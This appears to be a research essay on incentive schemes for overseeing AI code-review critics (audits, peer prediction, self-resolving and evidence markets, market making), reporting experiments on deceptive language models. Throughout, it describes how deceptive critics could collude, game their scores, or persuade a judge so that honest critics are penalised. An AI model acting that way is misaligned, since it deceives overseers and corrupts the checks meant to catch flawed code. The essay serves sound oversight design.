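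Rare audits also require very large penalties, which the overseer may be unable to collect. If a critic has only 100 units to lose, an audit rate of 1% limits its expected loss from any report to 1 unit. The overseer may also run out of money. If it runs a market, the lowest workable audit rate is the most it could owe with full audits, divided by its budget. For example, if critics move an LMSR price from 0.50 to 0.74 with b = 100, the overseer could owe 39 units with full audits. With a budget of 1,000 units for that change, it would have to audit at least 3.9% of the time.

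Chen, Kash and colleagues assume that traders have no outside interest. A random audit keeps the average penalty for a lie the same as under full observation, so it deters the fifth critic no better. If the critic wants only one flawed change approved, an audit rate of 1% gives it a 99% chance of escaping any penalty.

### Paying critics to predict one another

If no audit can settle the question, the overseer can compare the critics' reports with one another. The simplest method rewards two critics when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

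The same thing can happen in code review. Suppose one change in five is flawed and two critics review each change. Each critic notices a problem in 70% of flawed changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones, independently of the other. A critic that notices a problem should put the chance of a flaw at 64%. But the chance that the other critic also noticed a problem is only 48%, so a critic rewarded for matching the other's report would report "no problem".

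*Peer prediction* corrects this by paying a critic for how well its report predicts another critic's report. It works in three steps:

1. Critic A reports "problem" or "no problem".
2. The overseer turns A's report into a forecast of critic B's report. The forecast gives "problem" a 48% chance if A reported one and a 15% chance if A did not.
3. When B reports, the overseer scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule and pays A accordingly.

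If B is honest and A noticed a problem, A expects a score of −0.69 for reporting it and −1.01 for hiding it. If A noticed nothing, it expects −0.42 for saying so and −0.67 for reporting a problem anyway. Honesty gives A the higher expected score in both cases, even though nobody ever learns whether the code was flawed.

However, the penalty for lying is smaller than it would be if the overseer could observe the truth. In this example, A loses 0.32 by hiding a problem, but would lose 1.01 if the overseer could score A's implied probability of a flaw against the truth. Because B's report is only a noisy substitute for the truth, an outside interest about a third as large as would otherwise be needed is enough to make A lie.

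A more serious problem is that critics can agree on an answer that contains no information. If A and B both report "no problem" every time, each scores −0.16 per change, while honest critics average −0.48. Neither can score higher by deviating alone. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* explains that most remedies need many similar tasks, so that the overseer can use statistical patterns in the reports to give uninformative agreement lower scores.

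Another remedy is to pay A only for the improvement that its report makes to the forecast of B's report:

ln P(B's report, given A's report) − ln P(B's report).

If the forecaster knows that B always says "no problem", A's report cannot improve the forecast of B's report and scores zero, while honest reporting scores 0.05 on average. But if the forecaster still assumes that the critics are honest, always saying "no problem" scores 0.09. The overseer must therefore keep updating the forecasts to match the critics' actual behavior. Even then, two critics that both say the opposite of what they see score the same as two honest ones, because each report still predicts the other equally well.

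Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and found little good evidence that they make people more truthful, likely in part because people can't follow how their answers affect their pay. A capable AI critic might understand how it is scored, but it could then also work out which agreements with other critics would raise its score. These mechanisms also assume that respondents don't care how their answers are used, which is false when a respondent has an outside interest in the result.

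### A test on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Several "participants" answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", calculates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert reads is given the increase in log-probability as a score, averaged over all pairings. Answers typically contain 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, so a participant can earn credit for an explanation that helps the expert predict where others will go wrong.

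The 37,079 questions came from existing tests in 85 subject areas, and the scoring never used the correct answers. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model directly to judge the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

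Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. They argue that a weak expert relies heavily on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does a lot of damage.

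Expert size was a less reliable guide in another of their tests, which paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Across six pairs, the honest copy scored higher on an average of 70% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, 58% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Results for individual combinations ranged from 44% to 81%. Even in the best case, the deceptive copy scored higher on about one question in five, which is a problem for an overseer who cares about a single verdict.

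Correctness also differs from honesty. When Qiu and colleagues compared the scores with whether each answer was right, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that rated the answers directly reached 0.24. All these correlations are low partly because the scores are continuous while each answer is either right or wrong. An overseer with a judge about as capable as the critics would probably do better to have it rate the answers directly.

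The method's resistance to collusion depends on the expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, two deceptive participants still scored worse than the honest ones, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues proved that no participant gains by deceiving alone, but left collusion as an open problem.

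That proof assumes that participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. A second proof drops this assumption but requires a large, diverse pool. For yes-or-no answers and fairly modest differences in beliefs, the formula requires over 600 participants and as many experts for a 95% guarantee that no lie gains more than 0.1, so the proof is no help for a panel of five.

Most of the deceptive participants were also just following a prompt. One was a model from earlier work that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and peer prediction detected it too. But none of these models had learned to raise its peer-prediction score while lying, and Qiu and colleagues fixed the training pairs in advance. A model trained on the live score might find untrue answers that still help the expert predict the others, much as Rentschler and Roberts's solver found reasoning that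 its critics endorsed.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market uses the final forecast in place of the truth. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. When it closes, the operator pays the last few participants a flat fee and pays each earlier participant for how much its forecast improved on the previous one, judged against the final forecast. If everyone repeats the same uninformative forecast, the improvement payments are all zero.

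The final forecaster has seen more than anyone else, so its forecast should be the closest available substitute for the truth. The flat fee stops a participant just before the end from misleading the final forecaster with a false report and being paid for agreeing with the result. If several participants with independent evidence report between a participant and the final forecaster, one false report has much less effect on the final forecast, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* proves that honesty is then an equilibrium. The proof requires a common prior and evidence that is independent given the truth, so it would not cover copies of one model with the same blind spot.

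The design works better with many critics than with few. With five critics and a flat fee for the last three, the overseer could score only the first two. If there are many critics and the market closes with probability 0.2 after each report, any given critic has a 49% chance of being among the last three, where a false report does not reduce its fee. It also has a 20% chance of being last, when its report becomes the oversight signal and determines what the honest critics earn.

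In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) settle the question with evidence instead of a forecast. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where the evidence is test questions with answers. Traders can submit a forecast, evidence or both. After K pieces of evidence arrive, the operator calculates the share supporting each option and draws the winner in a lottery that favours options with more support.

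The payments use an LMSR whose liquidity parameter falls as the evidence accumulates. A trader who submits good evidence without changing the price earns a reward, which is largest when the market is most uncertain. (For a manipulator, the falling parameter also means that the price becomes cheaper to move later on.)

The lottery limits what a trader gains by withholding evidence. If a trader holds m of the K pieces of evidence, withholding some of them changes its forecast of the result by at most m/(τK), summed over all the options, where τ sets how random the lottery is. With m = 10, K = 100 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.1 in total, or 0.05 per option if there are two. But with two options and τ = 1, an option with all the evidence in its favour wins only 73% of the time. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues accept this and suggest that the market's creator can draw its own conclusion from the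 evidence, whatever the lottery picks.

Counting evidence makes sense for comparing two models but less sense for finding flaws, because one failing test proves a flaw in the code however many other tests pass. A critic that wants approval could submit dozens of trivial passing tests, and the overseer would need a good filter to remove them. The theorems also don't cover fabricated evidence. The proposal leaves that to a language-model judge, whose decisions traders can dispute by staking money. It rejects peer prediction, whose guarantees don't carry over when the people verifying the evidence may also be trading.

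In code review, evidence has one clear advantage over opinion. Anyone can run a failing test, so the overseer doesn't need to trust whoever submitted it.

### Scoring against a judge's final opinion

The overseer can also let a person make the final judgment. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed training two models. A predictor forecasts what a human judge will conclude. An adversary then writes the argument that will move the forecast furthest, and the predictor forecasts again. This repeats until the forecast stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and answers the question, and training rewards the predictor for forecasting that answer. After training, the overseer keeps only the predictor.

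The idea comes from a market in which a trader can change the event it bets on. The trader profits most from the action that moves the event's probability furthest from the current price. If the price is stable even though the trader could take any of these actions, then none of them can change the probability much. In Hubinger's procedure, the actions are arguments, including attempts to manipulate the judge, so a stable forecast should be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that matters.

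For this to work, the adversary must care only about its current move. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Paul Christiano had raised this objection to an earlier scheme by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar. Hubinger regards the requirement as an advantage, because it should be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

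The comments on the post raise several objections:

- *A settled opinion may be wrong.* The adversary looks for the most persuasive argument, which need not be the most relevant. Its first argument might even talk the judge into a verdict and into ignoring everything that follows. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may sometimes convince people more than true ones. His partial answer is to let each new version of the adversary question the previous one and expose its lies.
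- *The forecast may never settle.* If the predictor always gave the final answer immediately, the adversary would earn nothing. It could do better by choosing its arguments at random, so that the predictor can't tell what the judge will read. Hubinger replied that an adversary which takes account of how the predictor has adapted to it is not short-sighted in the sense he means.
- *The judge has to do too much.* In a debate, the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a thousand. Two debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single addition in about ten steps, whereas the market-making judge would need about a thousand. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums, but the judge would then be trusting answers it can't check, and two wrong answers could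 support each other.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tried a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025). Two copies of the same model played the predictor and the adversary for up to ten rounds, with no human judge and no training. The researchers compared the predictor's final answer with its first on five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense.

| Model family | Average gain in accuracy, by question set |
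|---|---|
| Qwen3, seven sizes | 6 to 10 points |
| GPT, five models | −1 to 3 points |
| Llama 3, four sizes | −1 to 5 points |

The adversary was told to move the prediction whether or not it was already right, so it is mildly encouraging that corrections usually outnumbered new mistakes. Qwen3 8B improved by 11 to 18 points, but gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse on four of the five sets. Some of the improvement may also come simply from answering again. There was no comparison with a model that reconsidered its answer without an adversary, so we can't tell how much.

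The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation because Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith and did not test deceptive agents. Their stopping rule was also loose. It counted a forecast as stable once the last three values lay within 0.2 of each other, so a forecast that went from 0.74 to 0.70 to 0.60 would count as stable even though it had just crossed the blocking threshold of 0.65.

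### Persuading the judge changes the answer key

If critics are scored against a judge's opinion, a critic that misleads the judge changes the answer used for scoring. The bitcoin traders on Polymarket did something similar when they moved the number that determined who got paid.

Suppose the judge would normally call the code flawed with probability 0.74, and the fifth critic's arguments reduce that to 0.20. An honest critic that still reports 0.74 has an expected Brier loss of 0.45, compared with 0.16 if it reports 0.20. A critic that optimizes only its score will therefore report 0.20 as soon as it detects that the judge has been persuaded, even if its own analysis still indicates that the code is flawed. The proper scoring rule, which would normally penalize the fifth critic for lying, now penalizes any critic that disagrees with the lie. The panel ends up unanimous, so the overseer can't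 detect the problem by looking for disagreement.

Using AI judges doesn't remove this weakness. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B decide how 1,189 real prediction-market questions had turned out, using the same search results. Combining their separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 83% of the time. When the models read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three achieved alone. Kota attributes the drop to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning from the others, even though no model had an incentive to deceive.

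Kota also found that when all three judge models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time. An overseer could let the judges decide only those questions and send the rest to people. This helps against manipulation only if the judges have not read the critics' arguments, because a persuasive critic could also lead them to agree confidently.

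### What a manipulator would have to control

| How the overseer settles the scores | What a manipulator would have to control |
|---|---|
| Random audits | Which changes the overseer audits, or what the audits find |
| Peer prediction | Enough of the other critics, or the model that makes the forecasts |
| Self-resolving market | The last report |
| Evidence market | A large share of the evidence, or whoever verifies it |
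| A judge's final opinion | What the judge concludes |

Random audits are the hardest of these for a critic to corrupt. Software can choose which changes to audit after all the critics have reported, and their arguments can't affect the test results. With peer prediction on a panel of five, a single critic controls only its own report, but three copies of one model form a majority. A judge's opinion is the most exposed, because critics explain their findings in order to influence the judge. The overseer can't block a manipulator's influence without also losing the explanations of honest critics.

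The overseer can still use a few audits to check a method that takes less work. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert for peer prediction by testing several candidates on tasks with known answers. An overseer could test judges the same way, by including changes whose flaws it already knows and counting how often the critics' arguments lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. The known changes would have to look like ordinary ones, since a critic that could recognise them would argue honestly about those and make false arguments only about the rest.
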